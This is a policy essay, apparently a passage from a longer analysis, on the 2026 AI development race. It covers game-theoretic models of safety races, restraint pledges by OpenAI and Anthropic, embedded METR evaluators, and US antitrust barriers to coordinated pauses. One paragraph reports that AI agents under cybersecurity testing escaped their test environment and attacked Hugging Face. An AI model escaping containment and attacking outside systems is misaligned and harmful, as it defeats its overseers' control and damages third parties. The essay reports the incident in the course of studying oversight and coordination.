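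Governments face a similar choice between selling chips and renting out access to them. A state that sells chips to a rival can later refuse to sell more or to service the ones it delivered, but it can't easily take them back. If it keeps the chips in its own data centres and lets the rival use them there, it can cut off access after a breach. A state that already denies its rival all chips has nothing left to withdraw, though it could offer access as a reward.

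Shared compute would also be a weak substitute for slowing down, at least in Gan's model. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. The common rule on capability research lowers that chance to 6% without increasing the share spent on safety.

### Promises of restraint in 2026

If B slows down, A faces less danger and has a better chance of getting ahead. B can speed up again whenever it likes, but it can't recover the lost time. A also can't check whether B is keeping its promise as simply as reading a meter.

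Before the current debate, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If the follower stopped competing, the leader would no longer have to cut safety to stay ahead. But Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or say what counts as close. It gives only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival would therefore find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken this promise.

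The promises of 2026 followed a security breach in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

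In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like that of employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

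Embedded evaluators could show whether a company is keeping its other promises, though they don't slow it down. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had offices at Anthropic and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

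Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that the two sides had clashed over information that can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, according to CNA. thezvi thinks this is why the companies have not given evaluators employee-like access. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections, though there the danger is a military attack rather than lost secrets.

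METR's reports may also help rivals judge how fast Anthropic is moving. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A rival deciding whether to hold back would want to know this, but it might also conclude from the findings that it had to hurry.

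In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and later said this had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it appears, because any chips it freed could have served paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of compute that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

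The White House Accord followed on 29 September. It includes no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from moving faster, and the race doesn't slow.

Anthropic announced two limits of its own on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving later ones. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't satisfactory by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security, but that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

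These limits are small compared with the danger that Amodei describes. According to The Straits Times, he recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the levels of capability he fears. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, and waits of 90 days at most 540.

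In Gan's model, each month of safety research makes all later systems about 8% less dangerous. As a rough estimate, if all three companies waited six weeks before the race began and nothing else changed, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%. One company waiting alone would probably have a smaller effect.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.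 Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and OpenAI's chief scientist admits the measure is hard to compare between companies.

Governments have promised less. In the second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each country learn from the other's accidents, but it doesn't slow either of them, and either could hide an accident without the other finding out. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". That sounds like a Deadlock, though a leader might say the same thing to get better terms.

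The table compares these promises.

| Promise | Does it depend on what rivals do? | Could rivals see a breach? | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | no | mostly, because METR can publish | staff time, some risk to secrets |
| Similar evaluators at OpenAI | Altman made it in reply to Anthropic's | once evaluators can publish | similar |
| OpenAI's September pause | no | hard to see from outside | some lost time |
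| White House Accord | six companies signed together | partly, through audits | probably small |
| US–China incident hotline | needs both governments | often not | small |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | no | probably, through METR | up to two weeks per model |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | no, only on its own safety work | probably, through METR | at least six weeks, partly offset |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | yes, they need common standards | not reliably, without a verifier | possibly large |

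Anthropic's delay depends on its own progress, not on what other developers do. Its promise would stay the same if OpenAI raced ahead in December, so it lacks the threat that sustains cooperation in the repeated game. Anthropic could still decide to speed up, and OpenAI may expect it to, but neither company has said what conduct would provoke this.

Retaliation would also be awkward. If Anthropic sent its evaluators away, OpenAI could do the same, but this would hurt Anthropic only if it wanted to know what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI could hurt Anthropic more by speeding up, but that would increase the danger to both. The companies that signed the Accord could publicly accuse one another of breaking it, and the bad publicity might matter more than any formal penalty.

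Even an unconditional promise can build trust if keeping it requires a sacrifice. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is a conditional cooperator. If B signs an agreement that requires no sacrifice, A learns nothing, because any company would sign it. But suppose four in five conditional cooperators would accept a delay that puts them at a disadvantage, and only one in five of the other companies would. If B accepts the delay, A should raise its estimate to 50%.

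By this standard, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay are better evidence of willingness to cooperate than the Accord is. But both companies also faced public alarm, and either might have wanted the time to fix its own security. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% early on the day it announced its limits, according to The Straits Times. Investors therefore don't seem to have been very worried about the delay, though share prices move for many reasons.

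### Antitrust law

In the opening section's example, a court made cooperation worthwhile by fining a developer that withheld its findings. American antitrust law can instead discourage cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, so a court could punish A and B for agreeing to slow down, and it would not enforce the agreement.

Suppose that, in the running example, a cooperative agreement exposes each company to an expected penalty of 1 point a year. The agreement itself is the offence, so a company that signs and then cheats is also liable. Cooperating is then worth 2 points and cheating 4, while each company still gets 1 if the agreement ends. The critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.67. With a penalty of 2 points, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement, because keeping it is worth no more than having none.

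Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies can all bring cases, so the federal government's support for an agreement can't remove all the legal risk.

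Felstead thinks developers could probably test each other's models and share incident reports lawfully. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans would be riskier, and an agreement to pause could look like a restriction of output. He applies the law to coordinated pausing, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate precautions. A developer that reports a failure therefore loses less ground than if it stopped alone.

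| Version of the scheme | How developers come to pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | each decides for itself, under public pressure | low |
| Pausing agreement | they sign a contract with one another | considerable |
| Mutual auditor | each signs with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | uncertain |
| Legal requirement | a law or regulation orders them to pause | none |

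A strategy like tit for tat needs no contract. If A slows down on its own and speeds up again if B doesn't follow, there may be no agreement for a court to punish. But A and B would have to avoid discussing how slow is slow enough or what counts as a breach, because a court might then find that they had an agreement. Without that discussion, misunderstandings are more likely.

Existing exemptions help with research more than with restraint. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 applies the rule of reason to joint research under contract, and lets companies that notify the government limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But it doesn't protect agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific dangers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds that current law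 offers only partial protection, and warns of other legal risks, such as breaching a company's duties to its shareholders.

Cybersecurity is the usual model for sharing information about threats. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange such information from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the 2014 statement as a useful guide for sharing technical information, but says it doesn't necessarily cover coordination over the pace of development or the timing of releases.

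In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, which had described some arrangements the agencies would normally not challenge. They asked for views on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one several months later, according to AI Central. By October, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and the head of its antitrust division had offered to meet any AI company with a concern.

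AI companies disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both could be right, since talking about safety is less risky than agreeing to slow down. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

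A narrower proposal from two senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, Chinese attempts to steal data, and loss of control over AI. In September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal was part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. The proposal would protect exchanges like the Frontier Model Forum's, but apparently not an agreement to pause.

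Critics fear that an exemption would protect the leading companies more than the public. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, because the two together could keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

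Antitrust law can also stop companies from agreeing to be less safe. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recalls a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A broad exemption for anything companies call safety cooperation could protect a similar bargain in AI. Regulators could reduce that danger by approving each agreement separately, but this would take time and require the companies to reveal more about their plans.

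A legal requirement to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem and provide an enforcer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in September Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation was pending, because laws take time. By November he was emphasizing legislation more. He proposed that public agencies or licensed evaluators test models and have the power to block their training or release. Diario TI contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, which relies on agreement between companies.

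An American law of this kind could give OpenAI and Anthropic a way to enforce restraint on each other, but it would not let either enforce restraint on a developer in China. That would still depend on what the American and Chinese governments could observe and how each would respond to a breach.
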